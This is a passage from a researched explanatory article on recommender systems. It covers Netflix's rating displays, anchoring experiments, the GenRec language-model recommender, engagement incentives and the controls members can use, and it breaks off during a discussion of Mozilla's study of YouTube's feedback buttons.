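None of the usual overrides could help a customer in this position. Deleting her account would not erase the copies of the data that, according to Koren and colleagues, more than 48,000 teams had downloaded.

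In 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, for which it planned to release information such as customers' ages, genders and postcodes. Subscribers sued over the first release, citing the re-identification research, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised privacy concerns. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010.

### What a lower error is worth

Koren argues that small reductions in RMSE can noticeably improve the few recommendations at the top of a list. This is plausible, but RMSE can also fall without changing the recommendations at all. Including Nora's bias of −0.3 lowers all her predictions by the same amount, which makes them more accurate but leaves her films in the same order. Koren's models with only biases got close to Cinematch's accuracy even though, as he points out, such models can't produce personalised recommendations.

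Squared error also favours safe films. Suppose that half the people with Nora's tastes give a film five stars and half give it one. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 3, so the film ranks below one that everybody considers a 3.5. But Nora might well prefer an even chance of loving a film, particularly if she can turn off a bad one after ten minutes. John Riedl, a computer scientist who had worked on GroupLens, told Communications of the ACM that it is fairly easy to build a recommender that never makes a stupid recommendation, but he thought designers should accept more errors in return for more happy surprises.

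The contest also tested predictions only for films that customers had chosen to rate. A service choosing what to show needs predictions for all the others too, including films Nora would never have picked herself. Even a perfect prediction for one of these would not settle whether to show it, because she might have found the film anyway or spent the evening on something better. A company could equally use the same predictions to show her the films she would like best or the cheapest films she would put up with.

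## Netflix's displayed ratings and experiments that altered such ratings

Netflix has shown various numbers and labels beside its titles. Some predict how a particular member will respond, while others summarise what many members have watched or liked, and members have often mistaken one kind for the other. Experiments on other services suggest that seeing either kind of rating moves people's own ratings towards the number shown, even when that number is false.

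### Stars, thumbs and percentages

Until 2017, the stars beside a title on Netflix were a personalised prediction, but many members thought they showed the average rating. In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, its announcement of the change, Netflix attributed the confusion to shops and review sites, where stars show the average of everyone's reviews. The mistake was hard to spot because a prediction starts from the title's average and often ends up near it, and members would have had to compare their stars with a friend's to see a difference.

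The confusion could also distort members' ratings. A member who thought her stars went into a public average might have given five to a worthy documentary she struggled to finish, because she wanted other people to see it. Netflix would have taken this as a sign that she wanted more documentaries.

In April 2017 Netflix began replacing stars with a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and the predicted rating with a percentage match, according to Engadget's *Netflix's overly simplified thumb ratings are here* (2017). Netflix made the change partly to reduce confusion and partly to collect more ratings. In a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs brought in 200% more ratings than stars, according to Samuelson's *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017).

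Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, gave a further reason at a press briefing that Variety covered. He said members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Yellin concluded that behaviour is a more important signal than ratings. This follows if the aim is to predict what people will play, but the stars may have better reflected their considered preferences.

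Tripling the number of ratings does not necessarily triple the information they provide. *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture by Sami (2009), summarises experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. Scales with more stars gave slightly more accurate predictions, and a plain choice between like and dislike made people's ratings more positive. In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up for titles that members love, having learned that feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". According to ecoustics, people used it more than any other option in testing.

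The percentage match is a personalised prediction, as the stars were. Variety reported that a title that suited a member almost perfectly might show 98%, while one below 50% would show no figure, so members had to work out that a missing number was a bad sign. Netflix said in 2017 that the match came solely from its analysis of a member's own viewing habits and behaviour, and did not measure popularity. But its help page, *How to rate TV shows and movies*, also lists the ratings of members with similar tastes among the things Netflix looks at. Each profile gets its own figure, but other people's ratings can still affect it. Members may also misread the percentage as the share of critics who liked a title, because the review site Rotten Tomatoes uses a percentage that way.

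Two other labels do summarize many people's responses. One is the Top 10, which Netflix launched in February 2020 (MacRumors, 2020). It lists the most popular titles in the member's country and changes every day. Everyone in the country gets the same list, but Netflix moves the row up or down the page according to how relevant its titles are to each member. The list measures popularity, so a series that millions of people started and disliked could still appear on it.

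Netflix gives the Most Liked label to the titles with "the most positive ratings". It doesn't explain on the help page whether this means the largest number of thumbs up or the largest share, and the two measures can rank two titles in opposite orders. For example, a film with 900,000 thumbs up out of 1.5 million ratings has more thumbs up than a film with 95,000 out of 100,000, but a smaller share of positive ratings (60% compared with 95%).

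In September 2025, Netflix's help page still described the thumbs, the percentage match and the Most Liked label. According to the page, the Most Liked label appears only on televisions, web browsers and Android devices, and some older devices still show stars, so what a member sees in 2026 probably depends partly on her device. Netflix's DVD service also kept the stars, according to Associated Press' *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up* (2017), but Netflix closed that service in 2023.

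### A fair average for a title with few votes

Suppose one film has five ratings, all of them five stars, and another has a thousand ratings that average 4.4. The first film has the higher average, but it probably wouldn't if a thousand people had rated it too.

The usual remedy is to give every title some imaginary votes at a typical score. If a title has n real votes with an average of R, and the service adds m imaginary votes at a score of C, then

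weighted average = (m × C + n × R) / (m + n)

If the service adds 50 imaginary votes at the typical score of 3.6 to each film, the film with five votes gets (50 × 3.6 + 5 × 5)/55 = 3.73, and the film with a thousand gets (50 × 3.6 + 1,000 × 4.4)/1,050 = 4.36. The first film stays close to the typical score because it has so few real votes, while the second stays close to its own average of 4.4. The first film would need 60 five-star votes to overtake the second. GroupLens used the same idea when it gave less weight to correlations based on only a few shared ratings.

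Expected squared error is lowest when the number of imaginary votes, m, equals σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of votes for the same title and τ² is the variance of the true averages of different titles. For example, if votes typically fall about one star from a title's average, and titles' averages typically fall about half a star from the overall mean, then m = 1/0.25 = 4. The two films would then score 4.38 and 4.40. A service that adds 50 imaginary votes is much more cautious than these figures justify, but it may have a good reason, because with only four, the director's five friends could put his film almost level with one that a thousand strangers liked.

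Caution has a cost for new titles, though, because an excellent film looks ordinary until enough people have voted for it.

### Who chooses to rate

A weighted average can adjust for too few votes, but not for votes from an unrepresentative group. Suppose the one in ten members who are horror fans would give a film 4.5 stars and everyone else would give it 2. The average across all members would be 2.25. If only the horror fans watch and rate it, its average will be 4.5, and a thousand more votes from them will only increase the weight given to that average.

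Even without a recommender, people mostly watch films they expect to like, which biases ratings upward. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, argues that recommenders make this bias considerably worse by steering people further in the same direction. Netflix's aggregate ratings should therefore become more favourable as it gets better at matching films to members, and a Most Liked label may partly reflect how well Netflix chose a film's audience.

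People also decide whether to respond at all. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied a prompt on the MovieLens home page that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members left 98.8% of the 3 million prompts unanswered. Those who respond to such requests may differ from everyone else in how strongly they feel about films or how much they enjoy rating things.

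The resulting average of 4.5 reflects the opinions of people who chose the film and then rated it. This is more useful to a horror fan than the true average of 2.25, but it misleads a member who dislikes horror and thinks 4.5 is the average across all members.

### What false predictions do to ratings

Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested whether a displayed prediction changes the rating that follows. They asked MovieLens members to rate films again. Some saw no prediction, while others saw their own earlier rating presented as a prediction, which the researchers had randomly left unchanged, raised by one point or lowered by one point. According to Sami's summary, members repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and did so more often when the prediction was accurate. Those who saw an altered number tended to shift their rating in the same direction.

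These members were rating films they had seen before, so they may have relied on the displayed rating when they couldn't remember a film well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ruled out that explanation by showing people something new and asking them to rate it immediately. An earlier version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the designs and figures for three experiments.

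In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and told others 1.5, although no system had predicted anything. Some heard the supposed prediction before the episode and some afterwards. The table shows their average ratings.

| Prediction shown | Seen before the episode | Seen after the episode |
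|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The timing of the prediction made no significant difference, so it probably affected how people turned the experience of watching into a rating, rather than the experience itself. Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust too little.

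Another experiment used a real recommender, built on the item-to-item method that Amazon made popular. Each of the 197 participants watched a show they hadn't seen before. The researchers added 1.5 stars to the system's prediction for some, subtracted 1.5 for others, and showed a third group the true prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. Seeing the true prediction had no detectable effect. Ratings in that group averaged 0.13 above it, compared with 0.14 for people who saw no prediction. This fits the GroupLens trial, in which predictions were just as accurate for readers who hadn't seen them before rating.

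In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the predicted ratings by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. For each star added or subtracted, people's own ratings rose or fell by about 0.35 stars. The correlation between the alterations and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so some apparently didn't follow the predictions at all.

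In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues put the general size of the effect at 0.35 stars for each star of difference in the displayed rating. Their own television experiments suggest a smaller effect. A three-star difference in the displayed rating changed people's own ratings by 0.70 stars for the sitcom and 0.52 for the personalised shows, or 0.23 and 0.17 per star. Perhaps people have firmer opinions about a television episode than about a joke, or perhaps seeing 40 predictions in a row encouraged the joke raters to rely on them.

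The effect extends beyond how people use a star scale. In a later study that the review describes, people named their own price, up to 99 cents, for songs they had just sampled. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased what they would pay by almost 20%.

The same research team compared personalised predictions with averages of other users' ratings and found that both moved people's ratings by similar amounts. Showing both together had no more effect than showing one. So Netflix members who mistook their predicted stars for an average were probably influenced about as much as those who understood them.

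The form of the display matters more. The team tried seven ways of showing a prediction, and although none eliminated the effect, it was smaller with graphics than with numbers. It was also stronger when people rated on the same scale as the prediction. Since 2017 Netflix has shown percentages and collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the effect, but according to the review this still needs testing. Ranked lists without ratings had no discernible effect on how people rated the items. If this holds for Netflix, the Top 10 row may change what members watch without changing what they think of it.

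### Whether people notice

Cosley and colleagues found that MovieLens members could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but their ratings still moved towards the false numbers. Detection gives users some protection, because they can stop using a recommender they distrust. However, it is much harder to spot which predictions are wrong than to sense that a system is unreliable, since a viewer who sees 4.5 beside a comedy can't look up the unaltered prediction.

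In the sitcom experiment, the researchers told some of the participants who saw the prediction before the episode that the system was in the early stages of development and that its prediction was tentative. With this warning, the difference in ratings between those who saw 4.5 and those who saw 1.5 was 0.25 stars, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.70 stars without it. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. However, the two differences are 0.45 stars apart, with a standard error of roughly 0.35 on the published figures, so chance could easily account for the gap. A warning may well help, but about 60 people in each comparison were too few to establish that it does.

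### False votes and parallel charts

On sites that display totals or averages, one person's altered rating changes the figure the next person sees. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the result on a news site where users voted comments up or down and could see the net score. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one false up-vote, others one false down-vote, and left the rest alone.

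The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A false down-vote also attracted more down-votes, but other users cast enough up-votes to cancel the effect. Users couldn't know that a researcher had cast any of the votes, yet they corrected scores that seemed unfairly low and not those that were too high. Resnick and colleagues expected the reverse on Usenet, with low scores likely to persist. The results may differ because people could still read and defend comments with low scores.

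*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that used real download counts. Its 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences in a song's popularity between worlds could come only from chance and from people following one another.

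Showing download counts made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs those would be. The songs that did best among people who saw no counts rarely did badly when counts were shown, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. "Lockdown" came 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one group that saw counts and 40th in another. Both effects of the counts were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Netflix's Top 10 is also an ordered list of this kind, although Netflix members have usually heard something about the titles already.

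Salganik and Watts later falsified the counts by reversing the order of popularity partway through a similar experiment. Most songs then kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best ones recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because poor songs were now at the top of the chart.

Adomavicius and colleagues have repeatedly found anchoring with films, television, songs and jokes. However, no one seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026 of their 2013 experiments, or of those by Cosley, Salganik or Muchnik and their colleagues.

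### Choosing freely, judging less freely

A Netflix viewer can scroll past a 98% match, and some evidence suggests that her own hunch is worth trusting. Chen and colleagues examined 551 cases in which a MovieLens member guessed how she would rate an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on the site's data.

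Only about 2% of the 26,020 guesses led to a usable rating, so these ratings came from unusual members or involved unusually appealing films. Members might also have rated films to match their own guesses, another form of anchoring. Chen and colleagues checked for this with films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen. The guesses could not have influenced those old ratings, but still had a correlation of 0.67 with them. On these films, however, the trained recommenders did as well as the members or better. They were also about as good as members at ranking one person's films. Ignoring the predictions altogether would be a mistake, since they draw on other people's experience of films the viewer hasn't seen.

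Correcting the system is harder than ignoring its recommendations, because the displayed prediction may influence the rating a user submits. Suppose Nora would have given a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the service shows 4. If her rating moves by 0.35 stars for each star of error, she gives the film 3.35. The service records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1, so its predictions look more accurate than they are. If it then predicts 3.35 for a second viewer with identical taste, he gives the film 3.12, and a third, shown 3.12, gives it 3.04. The error soon fades in this simplified case. It would fade more slowly if the system averaged new ratings with old ones, and it might not fade at all if the prediction were too low and nobody watched the film.

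A company that deliberately inflated its predicted ratings would come closer to acting against its users' interests than one that only put its own productions in the top row. Users could still refuse any film, but they couldn't easily tell that the predictions were too high, and their own ratings would partly confirm them. None of these experiments is evidence that Netflix deliberately inflates its predictions.

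Hiding the predicted rating when asking users for their own may not prevent it from influencing them, because the ratings of people who saw a prediction before watching a 20-minute episode moved as far towards it as those of people who saw it afterwards. In 2022 Adomavicius and colleagues wrote that little research had looked at whether this influence lasts for a day, a week or a month.

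## What Netflix's home page infers now, and what members can do instead

A member who ignores the match scores still chooses from a page that Netflix has arranged for her. Netflix personalises which rows appear, which titles go into each row, and in what order. This arrangement matters because the vast majority of viewing that starts from recommendations comes from the first ten titles in the first ten rows, or 100 titles out of about 7,000, according to Zielnicki and colleagues.

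### The signals behind the page

Netflix estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title from what she has watched, how long she watched it and how she rated it. It also uses the behaviour of members with similar tastes and facts about the title, such as its genre, actors and release year. It takes into account the time of day, her preferred languages and the device she is using. In the newer version of the television app, Netflix updates the recommendations while she browses, for instance after she watches a trailer or gives a thumbs up.

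Netflix says the system does not use demographic information such as age or gender. *Does Netflix track your personal data?*, an article by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, gives this some support. CHOICE asked Netflix for the data it held on two accounts and found no age or gender for the one without advertising. The other account did include them, because Netflix asks for a date of birth and gender on its plan with adverts and uses them to choose which ones to show. Recommendations can still reflect a viewer's age, because viewing habits give clues to it. For example, a profile that plays preschool cartoons every afternoon is probably used by a young child.

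A new profile has no history, so Netflix invites the member to pick a few titles she likes, and starts with a varied set of popular titles if she declines. What she watches then supersedes those choices, and recent viewing counts more than older viewing. Koren found the opposite for star ratings, where predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. This may be because the two systems predict different things. A film Nora loved five years ago is still good evidence of how many stars she would give a similar one, but weaker evidence of what she wants to watch tonight.

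### From many rankers to one history

Koren's model stored a separate vector for each customer. A sequence model instead works out a member's tastes from the ordered list of what she has watched. Zielnicki and colleagues built a fairly simple one for their research. It gives every title a vector, as matrix factorisation does, and a neural network assigns a weight to each title in the member's history. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the vectors describes her current tastes. (The real model also transforms the vectors before and after adding them.)

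Suppose Nora watched two thrillers, each with the vector (1, 0), and then a comedy with the vector (0, 1). With equal weights, the sum is (0.67, 0.33), and the model ranks thrillers first. If training has set the weights to 0.6 for the latest title and 0.2 for each of the other two, the sum is (0.4, 0.6), and comedies come first. The model doesn't need to store a vector for Nora, so its size depends on the number of titles, not members.

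Netflix's production system has for some time used sequence models as part of a larger collection of models. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes specialised models for different purposes, fed by thousands of features that engineers designed by hand. A feature might be the number of comedies a member finished this month. Each new kind of content, such as games or podcasts, can require new features, changes to the models and more experiments.

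In 2025, Netflix engineers described a foundation model for recommendations, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. GenRec, which Netflix published in August 2026, starts from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### How GenRec ranks a catalogue

Li and colleagues found that ordinary language models suggest worldwide hits too often, invent titles that Netflix doesn't have, and personalise little. Netflix therefore trains an openly available model in two stages. The first teaches it about the catalogue and members' behaviour in general. The second, which Netflix repeats much more often, trains it to rank.

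The input is a member's history written out as text. A made-up example is: "Tuesday, 9 pm, television. Finished a Danish crime series in four days. Gave a heist film a thumbs up. Predict the next title she will play." Netflix describes long plays and thumbs up in detail, summarizes binges, and leaves out very short plays. This trimming cut the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 1,700 and the running cost to about a third, with almost no loss of accuracy.

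GenRec's language model condenses a member's whole history into one vector. An added component, the ranking head, combines that vector with a learned vector for each title to produce a score. This ranks the entire catalogue in a single pass, without writing recommendations as text. It also rules out invented titles, since only titles in the catalogue have vectors.

During training, GenRec turns the scores into probabilities and compares them with what the member actually played. If it gave that title a probability of p, the ranking loss is

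loss = −w × ln(p)

where w is a weight for that particular play. Suppose GenRec gave two plays a probability of 0.1 each. Without weights, both would have a loss of 2.3. If the first has a weight of 2 and the second 0.5, their losses are 4.6 and 1.15, so the first has four times as much influence on what the model learns. The complete loss adds a smaller task, predicting the text itself, which helps preserve the model's command of language.

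Netflix uses the weights to build its aims into the model. Retention is slow to measure and noisy, so separate reward models estimate which short-term events tend to precede good long-term outcomes. They favour plays that encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching over time. Other rewards adjust the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and older titles, to meet business objectives. Li and colleagues warn that without such weights the model might recommend too much binge-watching, or favour videos over games. Many members would see the first as a fault, but the second is a problem mainly for a company that wants people to play games.

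### A gain of 0.006%

In tests on past data, GenRec beat the production system by 1.6% on mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives 1 point if the title a member chose was first on the list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/10 if it was tenth, and so on, then averages the points. GenRec used about 40 times fewer labelled examples in its second stage, but that figure leaves out the data used in the first stage. The first stage by itself improved ranking by 10% to 20% over an ordinary language model.

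Netflix then ran GenRec on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, in parts of the service that compute recommendations in batches. The core metric rose by 0.006%. Li and colleagues don't name the metric but report statistically significant gains on both short-term and long-term measures.

The result is good evidence that a language model can match a mature recommender on these parts of the service with far less hand-built machinery, which mostly benefits Netflix's engineers. It does not show that members would notice any difference, that they were more satisfied in ways the company's own metrics do not capture, or that GenRec would do as well elsewhere on the page. Li and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the research, call it "our first step" towards a system built around language models.

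### Simulating a worse home page

The earlier estimates that engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with a popularity list and 4% with matrix factorisation come from a simulation. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of members' choices to 35 days of viewing in early 2025, then used it to predict how members would respond to different home pages. Engagement here means the chance that a member watches something on a given day, not the number of hours they watch.

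In the model, a title's score for a member is the match between her tastes and the title, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Random noise accounts for the rest of her choice, which leads to

chance of choosing a title = e^score / (1 + sum of e^score over all titles)

The 1 represents watching nothing on Netflix. As a made-up example, suppose e^score for a thriller is 0.02 for an average member and 0.2 for a thriller fan, and the e^score values of all the other titles add up to 1. Recommending the thriller triples its e^score.

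| | Not recommended | Recommended | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| Thriller fan | 9.1% | 23.1% | 14.0 |

The fan who gets the recommendation is 22.1 points more likely to watch than the average member who doesn't. Of this gap, 8.1 points are selection, because the fan was more likely to watch anyway. Another 1.9 points are exposure, the increase that the recommendation would also have produced in the average member. The remaining 12.1 points are targeting, the extra effect the recommendation has on the fan. For real titles, the shares given earlier were 51.3% for selection, 6.8% for exposure and 41.9% for targeting.

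Both people in the example get the same bonus, and the fan responds more only because she was already closer to watching. The published model also gives a title the same bonus for every member, and Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture differences in how responsive individuals are. The 41.9% is therefore partly a product of the formula and doesn't measure how persuadable particular members are.

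The model has some experimental support. Netflix randomly assigned members to eight groups of about a million each and showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films instead of series. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated with the actual shifts at 0.86. However, these were modest changes that Netflix makes routinely, and a page of random titles would be a much larger change. The researchers suspect the true losses would be bigger than they estimate, because members would stop trusting such a page.

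The researchers, five of whom had a financial stake in Netflix, avoid precise claims about the value to users because the bonus could represent several effects with different implications for welfare. A member might learn from a recommendation that a film exists or that it would suit her, or the recommendation might just put the film where she will see it first.

### Two months of improvements

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix withheld better recommendations from some subscribers. It involved 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it. The table shows how the group that received the improvements differed from the control group.

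| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs up | +0.57% |

These effects are small, but they add up at Netflix's scale. Aridor and colleagues say recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of 2026, although the 80% figure comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's 2015 article. If GenRec's unnamed metric were hours watched, even its 0.006% gain would amount to nearly 6 million hours over that half-year.

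The improvements also shifted recommendations and plays from the most popular 5% of titles towards the next 45%, with little effect on the least popular half. Recommenders tend to favour hits when they have little data on other titles. Aridor and colleagues think the updates helped the system make better use of its data on moderately popular titles, but it still had too little on the least popular ones.

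It is harder to tell whether members enjoyed their evenings more. They found more titles that they liked or stayed with, but they also started more titles, and the shares of plays that earned a thumbs up or lasted 30 minutes fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the extra plays, since the titles a member gets to later tend to suit her less well, and conclude that average quality was about the same. Hours rose less than plays, which is consistent with somewhat more sampling.

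Their theoretical model has the same kind of bonus. Each title has a true value to the member, and a recommendation adds a bonus to how attractive the title looks. The member chooses the title with the highest total, or nothing if every total is below zero. Suppose a little-known thriller is worth 0.5 to Nora, a hit series is worth 0.3, and the bonus is 0.4. If Netflix recommends the hit, its total is 0.7, so she watches it instead of the thriller. If a better system recommends the thriller, she watches that and gets 0.2 more value than she would from the hit.

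But suppose it's late, and the best thing in the catalogue is worth −0.2 to her because she would rather sleep. A recommendation raises its total to 0.2, so she watches it. Engagement goes up, but she is worse off. Some of the bonus is a real benefit to her if it represents time saved on browsing, as Aridor and colleagues suppose, but not if it only represents prominence. Figures for plays and hours can't be used to tell these cases apart, and thumbs are the paper's only measure of what members said about a title. All six researchers were Netflix employees.

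### What a member can change

Each of the overrides open to a Netflix member affects a different part of this process.

| Override | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search | What she watches now | Netflix's predictions also influence the results |
| Thumbs down | The evidence about her tastes | Netflix doesn't give its weight |
| Hide viewing history | Which past viewing counts | Takes up to 24 hours, and playing the title again undoes it |
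| New profile | All the evidence, which starts afresh | Good predictions go too |
| Turn off autoplay | Whether the next episode or a preview starts by itself | The ranking stays the same |
| "Tune Your Recommendations" | Whether a title reappears in AI Discover | Only some members have it |

Netflix has offered a small group of members with iPhones and iPads an opt-in trial of a search that accepts requests in their own words, which makes searching easier for those who can't name what they want. Members can also bypass the home page unofficially. CHOICE explains that typing a genre's code number into a web browser's address bar brings up categories as narrow as "Spy Action & Adventure", though Netflix has shut down some of these over the years, including "Cool Moustaches".

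A thumbs down may matter more in one month than in another, because the routine updates that Aridor and colleagues list in their experiment include changes to the weights of plays, viewing time and thumbs. It is still a clearer signal than switching off a bad film after two minutes, since GenRec leaves very short plays out of the viewing history.

The parent whose home page is full of cartoons would do better to hide them from her viewing history. According to CHOICE, she can open her account in a web browser and hide individual titles or everything she has watched, and after 24 hours Netflix stops using them for recommendations. If she hides only the cartoons, Netflix can still use the rest of her history. Any cartoons the child watches later will still affect her recommendations, so she should probably also give the child a separate profile.

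The autoplay settings act on a member's behaviour rather than on the evidence Netflix uses to infer preferences. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user may continue to the next item without wanting to. Autoplay makes this easier, and a member who turns it off has to decide to continue. This may be the most useful setting for someone who likes Netflix's recommendations but watches too many of them.

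AI Discover, a new tab that Netflix began testing on televisions on 3 November 2026, gives members a more direct way to correct recommendations. According to What's on Netflix, a news site that saw an early demonstration, Netflix uses AI to generate themes for each member, such as "Scare Me" or "Quick Watches". Members can pick a theme and narrow it down, but they can't type a request. A "Tune Your Recommendations" button beside each title lets them keep or reject the recommendation. If they reject it, Netflix asks whether they aren't interested or have already seen the title.

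That question is an improvement because behaviour alone can't answer it. Someone who scrolls past *The Godfather* every night may hate gangster films or may have seen it many times. But in the announcement quoted in TV Technology's *Netflix Deploys Beta ‘AI Discover’ Feature*, Netflix promises only to remember the rejection "in AI Discover", so the title may still appear on the ordinary home page. Only a small number of American members have the tab so far. They can ignore it, but they can't remove it or opt out of the test.

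### What a subscription rewards

Subscriptions give Netflix a reason to care about more than tonight's viewing. If the service keeps Nora up until two in the morning and she later decides that it's bad for her and cancels, Netflix loses her fee. GenRec's reward models accordingly give less weight to plays that don't tend to bring members back. A company that earned money only from clicks would have less reason to do this.

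The incentive is strongest when a member is close to leaving, and few are. The analytics firm Antenna estimates that 2.1% of Netflix's American subscribers cancelled in September 2026, the lowest rate in the industry (Hindustan Times, *Netflix, America’s Dominant Streaming Service, Has Hit a Wall*), though Netflix disputes that Antenna's data represent its business. If that were the monthly rate all year and everyone were equally likely to cancel, about 22% would leave within twelve months. Members may stay because they are pleased or because they have forgotten about the payment, and in either case Netflix can make the page somewhat worse without losing their money.

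Cancellations are also too rare and too slow to train a recommender on, so Netflix uses substitutes such as repeat visits and sustained viewing. These may correlate with retention partly because people who already like Netflix both use it more and stay longer. In that case, persuading a less enthusiastic member to watch more won't necessarily make her stay, and it won't prove that she is better off.

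Netflix had no adverts when Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that revenue and value to members were nearly the same thing. Now that it shows adverts on its cheaper plan, an extra hour of viewing by a member on that plan is valuable to the company whether or not it affects her decision to renew. The Hindustan Times reports that Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, had complained internally for months that Americans were watching less. Mediasat's *Netflix tests AI-powered recommendations in its TV app* (2026) relays Variety's view that AI Discover is partly an attempt to reverse the decline.

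Netflix also has its own productions to promote. It pays for a series whether or not people watch it, so it has a motive to show new releases to members who would prefer something older. Sarandos conceded in a Bloomberg interview, which Infobae's *Un director de Netflix reconoció que la app puede ocultar lo que* (2026) summarises, that the app sometimes buries what a person wants under new releases she didn't come for. He described these cases as mistakes in presentation.

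Other accounts suggest that some of it is deliberate. Mediasat cites press reports that executives have intervened in the recommendation algorithm to push certain titles or genres. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Shake-ups and layoffs reveal a culture clash inside Netflix* (2026) describe disputes between Hollywood executives and Silicon Valley engineers over how to promote titles. Netflix declined to comment, and a person close to the company denied any such divide. These accounts don't establish that the ranking favours Netflix's own productions over equally suitable films from other studios.

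GenRec's rewards for balancing new and older titles show how a commercial preference could enter the ranking without an executive adjusting it. The rewards could just as well benefit members, because a new series has no viewing history and the system can't learn whom it suits until somebody sees it. A member who finds a new series in her top row can't tell whether Netflix put it there because she would like it, to build its audience, or to find out whether she likes it.

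## Whether YouTube's feedback buttons work, and control by written request

YouTube, like Netflix, doesn't publish how much weight it gives its feedback buttons. Two groups of researchers have measured the buttons' effects from outside the company, but the button that worked best in one study worked worst in the other.

### Four ways to reject a video

A signed-in YouTube viewer has four main ways to reject a video. She can open it and press the dislike button, choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from the menu beside a recommendation, or delete the video from her watch history.

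The first three give YouTube evidence against a video or channel, while deleting a video removes evidence that she likes it. A June 2026 copy of YouTube's help page lists dislikes and both menu options among the site's primary signals. According to the page, the homepage relies mainly on watch history, while suggestions for what to play next depend mainly on the current video.

### Mozilla's placebo button

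Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?* in 2022. Its researchers had built a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation on YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what the button did. For some volunteers it sent YouTube a dislike, and for others it sent one of the other three kinds of feedback. For a control group the button was a placebo that sent nothing, as Mozilla explained to volunteers in advance.

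Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers from December 2021 to June 2022, although only 6,147 of them rejected any videos. The researchers paired each rejected video with every later recommendation to the same person. Research assistants then judged about 44,000 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

According to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, the most effective of the four controls was "Don't recommend channel", which prevented 43% of bad recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

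These percentages are reductions relative to the placebo group. Tubefilter (2022) reports that the rate of bad recommendations was 39% with the placebo, 35% with a dislike or "Not interested", and 28% after removal from the history. These rates are shares of the pairs that the assistants judged, many of which Mozilla had picked because they were likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that the true rate in the placebo group was about 2.3%, based on a machine learning model that assessed the other pairs.

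Even a rate of 2.3% produces many similar videos, because the average volunteer received about 25,000 recommendations during the study. If someone rejects a video and then sees 10,000 more recommendations, about 230 of them will resemble it. If "Don't recommend channel" prevents 43% of those, 131 remain.

That control did better at its literal task of blocking the channel. Videos from the rejected video's own channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% among people whose button blocked the channel. People who later watched the channel anyway may account for some of the remaining 0.1%, but Mozilla doubts that they account for all of it.

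### YouTube's objection

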